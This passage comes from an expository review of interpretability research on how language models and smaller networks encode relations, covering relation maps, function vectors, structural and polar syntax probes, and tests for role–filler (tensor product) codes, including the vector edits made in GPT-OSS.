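The first term is the projection of the subject's vector onto a fixed direction, *W*ᵣᵀ*d* (*W*ᵣᵀ is *W*ᵣ with its rows and columns exchanged), and the second is the same for every subject. The direction works like a feature for "plays the trumpet", which is the two-place predicate "*x* plays *y*" with "the trumpet" in place of *y*. Chanin and colleagues used a similar step in 2024, according to *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025). They applied an approximate inverse of the map for *city in country* to "France", "Germany"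 and "Italy", and got three directions that could classify cities by country.

Some studies define relations in a way that comes close to this. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear classifier can predict a model's answer to a question from the vector of the preceding text alone. One question was about the tense of a sentence, with the possible answers "past", "present" and "future". The classifier's probabilities were very close to the model's own in Llama-3.1-8B and less close in Gemma-2-2B. But being in the past tense is a one-place property of a sentence, so the feature account predicts success on this test.

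A map adds structure that a plain list of features lacks, because one matrix produces the directions for "trumpet", "guitar" and every other instrument. The map for capitals, estimated from eight countries, matched the model's answers for most of the other countries, although each has a different capital. If the model read out each capital through an unrelated feature, eight examples should be little help in predicting the rest. Role–filler codes differ from lists of role-specific features in the same way.

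Christ and colleagues tested how specific the maps are by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map that represented only its own relation should fail on the others. Maps for the gender associated with a characteristic, an occupation and a university degree worked about equally well on one another's subjects, at around 65%. The map for occupations even did better on characteristics than the map made for characteristics. Maps for relations involving countries were also interchangeable, as were maps for relations involving opposites. They conclude that the maps are "property extractors", which retrieve something like "the associated country" whatever the exact relation.

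They also found that the maps contain a great deal of redundancy. In GPT-J, 47 separate matrices have about 788 million parameters. The researchers trained a small network in which every relation's matrix is a weighted sum of a few shared matrices:

*W*ᵣ = *c*₁(*r*)*M*₁ + *c*₂(*r*)*M*₂ + …

The weights *c* depend on the relation, and the matrices *M* are the same for all relations. With fewer than a million parameters, this network predicted the objects more accurately than the separate Jacobian maps did. For relations left out of training, however, it produced good maps only when they were nearly interchangeable with a relation in the training set.

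Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as *number plus 6* and *number times 9*, the network produced maps for arithmetic relations it hadn't seen, and these were right 96% of the time on average. A coarse property of the subject can't explain this, because 13 has to lead to 19 under *plus 6* and to 10 under *minus 3*. The map must therefore depend on the exact relation.

Rohweder and colleagues examined which part of an LRE contains the relation. They split each prediction into the part that depends on the subject, *W*ᵣ*s*, and the constant *b*ᵣ. They combined the constant for one relation with the subject part for another. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and 24 athletes whose sport and playing position the model had to name, so that the two relations would have different answers. The table shows how many answers were right for the relation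 that supplied the constant.

| Constant from | Own subject part | Subject part from the paired relation | Subject part from "is known for" | No subject part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12 of 22 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position | 19 of 24 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 22 of 24 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The map for capitals was just as accurate when its matrix was replaced with the one for largest cities. This suggests that the constant mostly determines which relation the map computes. The constant may raise the scores of capitals in general, while the part that depends on the subject raises the scores of everything connected with Australia, so that both raise Canberra's score. If so, the map finds the overlap between two one-place properties, "is a capital" and "is connected with Australia".

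The evidence for this reading is limited. The two relations in each pair are similar, and a subject part from a prompt about currencies preserved only six capitals and five largest cities. The researchers also chose one setting after looking at results for many of the same countries and athletes. *Father* and *mother* would make a harder test, because their answers are of the same kind and no general property like "is a capital" separates them. But the maps for those two relations almost never give the right answer, so the swap could not be tested on them.

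### How a subject's vector could hold its facts

A vector that contains many facts about its subject has to indicate which relation each fact belongs to. If Miles Davis's vector contained features for "trumpet" and "Alton", his birthplace, without marking their relations to him, the model could still answer "Where was he born?" by selecting the feature for a place. Selecting by type usually works, but it fails for someone who was born in France and lives in Spain, because both answers are countries.

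Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a code that solves this problem. In their construction, each subject's vector is a sum with one term per relation:

*s* = *B*₁*a*₁ + *B*₂*a*₂ + … + *B*ᵣ*a*ᵣ

Here *a*₁ is the vector for the subject's answer under the first relation, and the matrix *B*₁ places it in a part of the space reserved for that relation. A small MLP selects the part for the relation in the question. The formula has the same form as a role–filler code, with relations as the roles and answers as the fillers, so France can appear in one vector as a birthplace and in another as a place of residence.

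They prove that the number of dimensions this code needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. To find out whether training produces it, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall. When they kept the embeddings at their random starting values, so that the rest of the network had to store the facts, the models needed at least 512.

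A separate linear map for each relation could recover the answers from the learned embeddings almost perfectly. The researchers then used these maps to change a subject's answer for one relation. The network gave the new answer when asked about that relation, and its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same.

In another test they invented new facts, rewrote the subject embeddings to contain them, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so its MLP had learned a general way of selecting an answer. When networks had too few dimensions, about 80% of their mistakes were answers that were true of the right subject under a different relation, which is the error that the code predicts.

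These experiments show that a transformer can store relations this way, but large language models may not. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five pretrained models and could often read a subject's attributes from its vector, most easily between half and four-fifths of the way through the layers, but they did not intervene on those models. The interchangeable maps that Christ and colleagues found suggest that real models keep some relations less separate than this code would.

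On present evidence, the feature account fits stored relations better than contextual ones. A person has one birthplace and a limited number of other well-known facts, so a model can learn them as properties of that person and add them to the vector whenever the name appears. It can't do this for the captain and the baker, whose relation exists only in the prompt. Even for stored facts, each property has to include the relation ("born in France" rather than "France"), and the account also has to explain why one matrix can often read out the answers for a whole relation.

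### Function vectors

An LRE needs a subject before it gives an answer, but other work looks for a vector that represents the relation by itself. Suppose a prompt lists "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and ends with "early:". A capable model continues with "late", so it must have extracted the antonym relation from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts of this kind and combined the averages into one vector. Adding that vector to the model's activations as it processes a new word, with no examples in the prompt, can make it produce the word's antonym.

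Todd and colleagues argue that moving the activation by a fixed offset, from "early" towards "late", explains only part of a function vector's effect. If the vector worked purely as an offset, adding it just before the output should be enough. But adding it in late layers had almost no effect, and the drop was sharpest in the largest models. Later layers therefore seem to carry out the operation that the vector specifies. The researchers call the vectors references to functions.

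This differs from both parts of an LRE, since the matrix *W*ᵣ approximates the operation itself and the constant *b*ᵣ contributes directly to the final output. A function vector is also compatible with the feature account, because being a request for antonyms is a one-place property of a prompt. Like a feature for chasing, the vector identifies a relation without representing which words stand in it.

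If such a vector represents antonymy in general, it should change little with the language or form of the question. Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson tested this by comparing the vectors that models form on different versions of a task. They presented the work at a 2025 symposium led by Leshinskaya and Webb, *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*. They found a set of attention heads in the early to middle layers that encoded antonymy and translation consistently across languages, and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. These heads influenced the models' behaviour, and they could encode the right relation even when the model then answered incorrectly.

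The same heads did not linearly encode *predecessor of* or *successor of*, which Opiełka and Stevenson describe as more abstract relations. They suggest this may contribute to language models' difficulty generalising on complex reasoning tasks. The result is compatible with the accurate maps that Christ and colleagues found for arithmetic, because a model could have one reliable way of getting from 6 to 7 and another for getting from Monday to Tuesday, without a single vector that represents *successor of* in both cases.

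## Grammatical relations as distances and directions between word vectors

Grammatical relations such as *subject of* connect two words in the same text, so researchers can look for them by comparing the two words' vectors. A map for a stored relation instead starts from one entity's vector.

Linguists often describe these relations with a dependency parse tree. Every word except the root attaches to another word, its head, with a label for the type of relation. In "cats chase dogs", "chase" is the root, and "cats" attaches to it as its subject and "dogs" as its object. "Cats" is one step from "chase" and two steps from "dogs". Distance in the tree can differ a lot from distance in the text. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was" but is four steps from it in the tree, while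 "chef" is one step away.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix *M* that turns distances between vectors into distances in the tree:

‖*Mt*ᵢ − *Mt*ⱼ‖² ≈ number of steps between word *i* and word *j*

Here *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ are the two words' activations at some layer, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The same *M* has to work for every sentence. The researchers fitted *M* to sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts annotated with parse trees, by minimising the average difference between the two sides.

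Suppose the activations for "cats chase dogs" are

cats = (1, 0, 5)  chase = (0, 0, 1)  dogs = (0, 1, 4)

and that the third number represents something about the words' meaning. The matrix *M* = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]] removes that number and keeps the other two.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before *M* | Squared distance after *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats, chase | 1 | 17 | 1 |
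| chase, dogs | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| cats, dogs | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Before the transformation, the two animals are the closest pair. Afterwards, all three squared distances match the tree.

Hewitt and Manning tested two models that preceded today's chatbots: BERT, a transformer in which every token receives information from both earlier and later words, and ELMo, a recurrent network. For each new sentence, they connected all the words using the links with the smallest total distance, and counted how many of the true tree's links this recovered.

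| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |
| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Weighted averages of surrounding word vectors | 51.7% |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

*M* needed only 64 to 128 dimensions to reach its best accuracy, while the activations have 768 or 1,024, which leaves most of the space for other information.

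Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not know why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) offered a mathematical reason. Plain distances can match the grammatical tree of "cats chase dogs" if the words lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1. In "cats chase dogs today", "today" also attaches to "chase", so it has to be one unit from "chase" and two from "cats". The only point that fits is 1, where "dogs" already is, but "dogs" and "today" should be two units apart.

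With squared distances, each link in the tree can be a step of length 1 in a new perpendicular direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of steps between them. Coenen and colleagues prove that this works for any tree, and that *n* words need at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Random directions also work approximately. BERT follows this pattern only roughly. The average squared length of a single link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of relation, instead of always being 1.

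### The type and direction of a relation

Distance is symmetric, so it doesn't show which word is the head. It also doesn't show the type of relation. "Dogs chase cats" has the same three distances between words as "cats chase dogs". Hewitt and Manning fitted a second matrix under which a vector's squared length approximates the word's depth, its number of steps from the root. For BERT-large, this identified the root in 90% of sentences. Depth shows which of two directly linked words is the head, but "cats" and "dogs" both have depth 1, so it doesn't show who chases whom.

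The direction from one vector to the other could encode the missing information. After the transformation by *M*, the example has chase − cats = (−1, 0) and chase − dogs = (0, −1). If the first direction always marks the *subject* and the second always marks the *object*, "dogs chase cats" swaps the positions of the two animals. The distances stay the same, but the directions identify the chaser. Word analogies similarly use fixed offsets to represent relations between word meanings.

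In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) examined such differences in a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. They fitted structural probes in 11 languages, which recovered 77% of links on average. When they tested each language with a probe fitted only to the other ten, the average was still 70%, so several languages share much of the geometry. They then subtracted each word's transformed vector from its head's and plotted the results. The differences formed clusters that largely matched linguists' relation types, including separate clusters for subjects and objects, even though the probe was fitted without labels for these types.

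Some clusters followed word order instead. Adjectives before the noun were separate from those after it, and definite articles at the start of a sentence were separate from other definite articles. The evidence for the clusters is also only visual. Chi and colleagues used t-SNE, which mainly preserves which points are near each other, and a simpler projection of the same differences showed no clear pattern.

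Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, measured the directions between the vectors of linked words. Their polar probe is a single matrix trained to reproduce the tree distances and to make the differences between word vectors parallel for links of the same type and perpendicular for links of different types. To classify a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction for each type. Whether the link points along that average or against it shows which word is the head.

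The researchers tested BERT-large and two GPT-type models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They calculated how often two links of the same type were closer in direction than two links of different types, where 50% is chance. The polar probe scored 95%, compared with 80% for the raw activations and 74% for the structural probe. The structural probe's low score suggests that the clusters Chi and colleagues found don't correspond to one consistent direction per type. Diego-Simón and colleagues think the raw activations do fairly well because nouns, verbs and other word classes occupy different regions, which partly reveals the type of link.

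In a stricter test, a link counted only if the probe got its existence, type and direction right. The probe scored 70% on BERT-large, 63% on Llama-2-7B and 61% on Mistral-7B. BERT may have an advantage because its vector for "cats", unlike a GPT-type model's, can include information about the verb that follows.

The polar probe's two objectives conflict when a sentence contains the same relation twice. In "wolves know cats sleep", "wolves" is the subject of "know" and "cats" is the subject of "sleep", while "sleep" attaches to "know". If each link has length 1 and both subject links have the same direction, the words form a square:

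know = (0, 0)  wolves = (1, 0)  sleep = (0, 1)  cats = (1, 1)

"Wolves" and "cats" are three steps apart in the tree, but the squared distance between their vectors is 1, the same as for two directly linked words. A code with exactly one direction per relation therefore can't also reproduce all the tree distances, so training a probe involves a trade-off between the two.

Coenen and colleagues also looked for the type and direction of grammatical relations in attention weights. For each ordered pair of words, they listed the weights from every attention head in BERT-base and trained linear classifiers on these lists. One classifier detected whether two words were grammatically linked with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Another identified the type of link, out of 30, with 72% accuracy. Each attention weight is defined for a pair of tokens, so it can represent a relation even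 if neither word's vector contains it.

### Controlled sentences and newer tests

Most grammatical links are short, so a probe biased towards neighbouring words can still have a high average score on ordinary text. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of probe on 80,000 artificial sentences, using the same three models as the earlier study. Putting three words between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", reduced the share of correct subject–verb links by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. In ordinary text, the probes were no better than the raw activations for links ten levels down.

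A noun between subject and verb causes a different mistake. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to attach "moves" to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It did worse when both nouns were singular or both were plural, because the verb's form then didn't help identify the subject. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* had reported a better result for BERT-large, where subject and verb stayed close despite several intervening nouns, but it showed only a handful of sentences. In the 2025 study, BERT-large made somewhat fewer of these mistakes than the GPT-type models.

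Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several explanations. Most links in the treebank are between adjacent words, so the probes may learn to favour such links. The models might encode syntax on a curved surface that no linear probe can capture, or they might sometimes fail to represent the structure at all. The probes still did far better than a baseline that uses only word order. Their accuracy varied little with how predictable a word was, which suggests that they don't depend on familiar phrases.

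*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that accuracy varies widely between types of relation, declines with distance in the text, and is lower for relations whose heads have more varied vectors. The pattern was similar in five models, including GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and ModernBERT. Accuracy also declined with distance in similar ways for relations that linguists regard as similar.

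A second paper, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), used structural probes to look for finer distinctions than those in the trees the probes were trained on. It tested a theory from the Minimalist school of linguistics by comparing the distance between particular words across different constructions. The differences were modest, at about 5–20% of the distance in the reference construction.

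### What a probe learns for itself

Because researchers fit the probe to parse trees, it could learn some syntax from the treebank instead of finding it in the model. But a structural probe can learn only a limited amount this way, because *M* transforms each vector separately, without using the rest of the sentence. If the vector at "cats" contained only the word's identity, the probe could learn that nouns often attach to verbs, but it couldn't tell which verb this "cats" belongs to. That explains its poor results on ELMo's context-independent word vectors.

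Untrained networks provide a stronger check, because they mix information between words without having learned any language. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered 60% of links from such a network, but the trees it produced were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations. The polar probe identified relation types no better than chance on an untrained language model. The high scores therefore depend on something the models learned in training.

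Control tasks can also be adapted to syntax. A researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary rule, such as "attach to the first word of the sentence". A high score on the resulting links would show that the probe can memorise a rule for each word. Chi and colleagues avoid this problem for relation types by never giving their probe the labels, so it couldn't have memorised them.

Neither check rules out the possibility that probes rely on word meaning. A probe might attach "chef" to "cooked" because the two words are associated. Researchers can test this with nonsense sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which keep the grammar but replace the words with invented ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Maudslay and Cotterell in which probes did not generalise to such sentences. The language models themselves may have had trouble parsing the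 sentences, which could also explain the result.

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the tree can be read from the word vectors. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't establish whether the geometry affects the model's decisions. Establishing that would require editing the vectors within the dimensions that *M* uses. In "the hunter saw the wolf with the telescope", for instance, the edit could move "telescope" closer to "wolf" and further from "saw". If the model uses these distances, it should become more likely to answer that the wolf had the telescope.

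### Relation features and binding IDs

Wattenberg and Viégas propose training sparse dictionaries on the differences between token vectors rather than the vectors themselves, hoping to find "relation features". The four points for "wolves know cats sleep" show why this might help. Subtracting "know" from "wolves" gives (1, 0), and so does subtracting "sleep" from "cats". The subtraction removes the position of the verb, which differs between the two clauses, and leaves a direction that means *subject of*.

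One difficulty with this method is that ordinary features don't cancel, so the difference between "cats" and "sleep" would also contain the features for cats and for sleeping, and the dictionary might mostly relearn those. Another is that a sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs but only 19 grammatical links, so most of the training data would come from words with no direct relation. Some of these pairs could also look related. In the square, cats − wolves equals sleep − know, so a feature for the link between the two verbs would also be active on the two animals.

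The direction for *subject of* also has a simpler interpretation. Both subjects have 1 as their first number and both verbs have 0, so a probe could read "is a subject" from a single vector, as a monadic feature. The second number, which is 0 for "wolves" and "know" and 1 for "cats" and "sleep", shows which verb each subject belongs to. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that removing the direction for a relation might leave something like a binding ID, which links, for example, an adjective to its noun. In this idealised code, the grammatical relation consists of a role feature on one word and a match between two words. A list of features for separate tokens would include the role feature but not the match.

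## Experiments that test for role–filler codes in trained networks

Smolensky designed the tensor product representation (TPR) as a code that researchers could build into a network. In 1990 he suggested that networks might learn such codes by themselves, but he thought the training methods of the time were too weak for this. Later researchers have looked for these codes in networks that nobody designed to use them.

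Probes are poorly suited to finding role–filler codes. A structural probe, for example, can recover a parse tree from a small part of the activation even if the rest is organised differently. McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"), instead builds a copy of the whole vector from a list of fillers and roles, then tests whether the network can use the copy in place of the original.

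### How DISCOVER works

A network can be trained to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder produces the output from that vector only. If the network reverses new lists correctly, the vector must contain both the letters and their order.

The researchers first write each list as a set of pairs, such as Q in first position, M in second and Z in third. They then fit a linearly transformed TPR to the encoder's vectors, choosing the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix *W* and the constant *b* to minimise the average squared difference between the two sets of vectors. Finally, they use the fitted formula to calculate vectors for new lists and feed these to the original decoder without retraining it. The approximation accuracy is the share of these lists for which the decoder's whole output is correct.

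This can easily fail, because the formula allows only a narrow range of codes. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the vectors must satisfy

vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z)

Subtracting Q S removes Q from first position, adding V S puts V there, and the two copies of S cancel. The encoder contains many non-linear steps, and nothing in its design guarantees that its encodings follow this rule.

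### Role schemes

The experimenter has to decide in advance which roles to look for. The table shows how five role schemes describe the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from the end | third from the end | second from the end | last |
| Bidirectional | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
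| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role *r*, so the TPR becomes

*f*₁ ⊗ *r* + *f*₂ ⊗ *r* + … + *f*ₙ ⊗ *r* = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) ⊗ *r*

This is another form of the word-sum code, and it gives Q M Z and Z M Q the same vector. It therefore serves as the null hypothesis that the network encodes which items are present but not how they are arranged.

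The bidirectional scheme contains all the information in the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes, so it should fit at least as well as either. A good bidirectional fit therefore doesn't show that the network counts from both ends. The network could count only from the left, in which case the fitted vectors for "second of three" and "second of four" would be similar.

### Small networks trained on lists

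The method first appeared in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, by McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018). They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector as they go. Each network learned one of four tasks on lists of up to six digits. The table gives the approximation accuracy for each task. In the interleaving task, digits are taken alternately from the left and right ends of the list.

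| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The best-fitting roles depend on the task, and the networks seem to encode order only when the task requires it. A network that copies a list mostly encodes each item's position counting from the left, while one that reverses the list encodes position counting from the right. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and a bag-of-words scheme fits sorting networks almost as well as any other.

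None of the role schemes fit one design, which used two recurrent networks to read the list in opposite directions. This design also copied only 83% of lists correctly. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2018 that it might use roles they hadn't considered, a different kind of code, or no reliable code.

In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues extended the tests to four kinds of network, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. For each of the twelve combinations of network and task, they trained ten networks from different random starting points. The bidirectional scheme had an average accuracy above 99% for eleven combinations and 97.3% for the other. The bag-of-words scheme did poorly on all twelve. The neighbour scheme always did worse than the bidirectional one, even though it has 729 possible roles and the bidirectional scheme has 21, so a good fit requires more than a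 large number of adjustable vectors.

Two of the four kinds were transformers. A standard transformer gives the decoder one vector per letter, and the researchers fitted each vector with a single filler–role pair, so we can learn little from its results about how one vector can hold several pairs. For this reason they also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder receives only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to contain the whole list. The lowest score, 97.3%, came from bottleneck transformers trained to reverse lists.

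### Roles that nobody specified

A network may use roles that the experimenter wouldn't think of. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They trained a recurrent network on SCAN, an artificial language of commands in which, for example, "jump opposite left" means "turn left twice and then jump". The network carried out 98% of new commands correctly. But none of the six hand-made role schemes gave an approximation accuracy above 44%, and the bidirectional scheme, which had worked very well on lists, scored 11%.

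The researchers then added a component that learns which of up to 50 roles to assign. Accuracy rose to 95% when a word could have a blend of roles, and to 92% when they refitted the formula with exactly one role per word. The component is a recurrent network that reads the whole command, so it gives the fit more freedom than a fixed scheme would.

However, the learned roles had recognisable meanings. One role appeared only with the word "and", and another appeared only in commands containing "after", so the decoder could use them to determine the overall structure of the command. Other roles marked the last word before "after" and the last word of the command, which is where "twice" or "thrice" would be. The researchers wrote rules for assigning the roles, and these matched the component's choices for 98.7% of new commands.

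### Encoders that mostly ignore structure

Results for networks trained on ordinary sentences were much weaker. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues tested four encoders that each compress a sentence into one vector. On three of the four language tasks, such as rating the sentiment of film reviews, bag-of-words copies led to about the same classifications as copies with more structure. The fourth task was to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. For the tree-based encoder SPINN, copies with roles based on position in a tree preserved 76% of the classifications on this task, compared with 58% for bag-of-words copies.

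The researchers also tested analogies that should hold only under certain role schemes. For example,

vector("I see now") − vector("I see") = vector("you know now") − vector("you know")

holds if roles are positions from the left, because both sides reduce to "now" in third position. It fails if roles are positions from the right, because adding "now" changes the role of every other word. The analogies that require only a bag-of-words fitted all four encoders worst. The researchers therefore suggest that the encoders combine a bag-of-words with some incomplete information about structure. Soulos and colleagues later tested the same encoders with learned roles and still found no evidence of compositional structure.

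Like the sorting networks, these encoders may not have needed to record structure. Another model had already scored well on the entailment task while ignoring word order.

CLIP compares images with texts, using a separate encoder for each. Both encoders produce a single vector in a shared space. If both worked like a bag of words, registering attributes and objects but not which belong together, CLIP couldn't tell whether "a red cube and a blue sphere" or "a blue cube and a red sphere" describes an image. In 2022, Lewis and colleagues tested whether CLIP binds attributes to objects, with largely negative results. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), research by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in 2023 suggested that CLIP often pairs attributes with objects arbitrarily.

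The 2025 paper argues that CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words only when comparing images with texts, not within either kind of input. If so, an encoder's vectors can contain the pairing of colours and shapes even though CLIP fails to use it when matching an image to a caption. Some researchers have tried to improve the matching by adding mismatched pairs to the training data. Papers cited in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) investigate different possible causes of the failure, including the training data and the text encoder. These tests examine whether CLIP binds at all, so a failure doesn't rule out role–filler codes in models that do.

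### The vector at the end of a sentence

Large language models handle word order well, but they have no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore began with the vector at the full stop, the first token that can receive information from the whole sentence. They tested seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b, at five layers each.

To find out what these vectors contain, the researchers trained separate decoders to reconstruct the preceding text. The decoders were always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They typically reproduced more than 85% of lists of nouns and more than 50% of complex sentences, counting only word-for-word matches. The researchers then gave the same decoders vectors calculated from a fitted TPR.

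For simple sentences, a TPR with the roles *subject*, *verb* and *object* again gave perfect accuracy. But the subject of these sentences is always the second word, so the test can't distinguish grammatical roles from positions. On the complex sentences, where passives and subordinate clauses make it possible to distinguish them, bidirectional positions fitted much better than grammatical roles.

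The researchers had expected grammar to matter more, so they trained new decoders to produce parse trees instead of the original sentence, but bidirectional positions still fitted better. The full stop therefore seems to encode mainly each word's position. In "dogs were chased by cats", such a code would mark "cats" as the last word, and the network would still have to determine that the cats are the chasers. Soulos and colleagues mention that in BERT, by contrast, tree positions fitted the whole-sentence vector better than positions from the left or right.

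The decoders also did better with the copies of complex sentences than with the real vectors, although their training included no copies. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 71% with real vectors and 96% with copies. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real vectors follow the role–filler code only approximately, and that the fit produces a cleaner version. The fit may remove only noise, but it could also remove information that the model uses for other purposes.

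These results show that the information at the full stop is readable and fits a role–filler format. But the decoders were separate networks, so the language models themselves may not use this information.

### Replacing a language model's input vectors

To test whether GPT-OSS uses role–filler codes, the researchers replaced the vectors inside the model and let it produce its own answers. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence (into the passive, the present tense or a yes/no question). GPT-OSS scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and over 96% on the others.

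Each prompt began with instructions and at least one worked example, which were the same for every problem in a task. The researchers didn't change the vectors for this shared text, but they replaced the vectors for the problem itself with copies, at every token and in all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then had to answer the problem using only the copies.

The role schemes are different hypotheses about what each vector contains. Under each scheme, the vector at "helped" in "The spy helped the poet" would contain the following.

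| Role scheme | Contents of the vector at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | "the", "spy" and "helped", all with the same role |
| Own position | "helped" as the latest of three words |
| All positions so far | "the", "spy" and "helped", each with its position |
| Own task role | "helped" as the verb |
| All task roles so far | "the" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject and "helped" as the verb, each as seen from the verb |

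In the last scheme, a role is defined by two places in the sentence. "Spy" has the role *subject, as seen from the verb* at "helped" and *subject, as seen from the object* at "poet". The same earlier word can therefore contribute differently to the vectors at different tokens. For example, an adjective describing the spy should presumably affect the vector at "spy" more than the one at "poet".

This scheme gave the best results on all six tasks. On average, accuracy with the copies was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Schemes that put only one word in each vector did worse, so the vectors appear to combine information about several words.

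In five of the six tasks, the best scheme also had the most roles, which could have made it easier to fit. But for syllogisms, the best scheme had fewer roles than the one based on all positions (1,772 compared with 1,956). For Python programs, task roles for the current token alone did slightly better than all positions so far, with only 99 roles compared with 1,329. In the three sentence tasks, task roles had only a small advantage over positions, so these scores alone are weak evidence that the model's code is grammatical.

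### Editing one part of a vector

If a vector is a sum of filler–role pairs, a researcher should be able to replace one pair and leave the others unchanged. Soulos and colleagues introduced this test, called constituent surgery, on their SCAN network. They subtracted the fitted term for a word such as "opposite" and added the term for "around" in its place. The network carried out the edited command with high accuracy, even after several edits in a row.

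McCoy and colleagues used the same method to move words within a sentence. Suppose that GPT-OSS reads "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the aim is to make it respond as if the economists were the polite ones. At "tourists", the edit is

new vector = old vector − *W*(polite ⊗ object's adjective) + *W*(polite ⊗ subject's adjective)

where both roles are "as seen from the object". The constant *b* doesn't appear because it is the same before and after.

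One such edit isn't enough, because each vector is supposed to contain all the words so far. In the new sentence, "polite" comes before "stopped", so the vector at "stopped" must gain a term for "polite". The researchers therefore edited every vector that should change according to their formula, in every layer. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject produced the intended answer in 98% of cases. Moving a relative clause worked in 96% of cases and moving a prepositional phrase in 89%.

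Other edits changed a filler and kept its role. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked in 98% of cases. In the Python task, changing which function the program calls worked in 95%. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, the average success rate was 90.3%. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the code than a good fit to the full stop, because the model's answers changed as the formula predicts.

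When the researchers edited only the vectors at the words concerned, changing a filler worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's own token and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

### Grammatical position or word order

An edit that moves "polite" might change only its place in the word order. GPT-OSS doesn't add ready-made position vectors to the residual stream, so the edits can't simply have altered those. But the model could have learned its own code for word order. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two positions but give it different grammatical roles:

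- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian".

In both pairs, "popular" moves from the fifth position to the eighth. It moves to the direct object in the first pair and away from it in the second. If the edits changed only word order, the edit designed for one sentence should work on the other.

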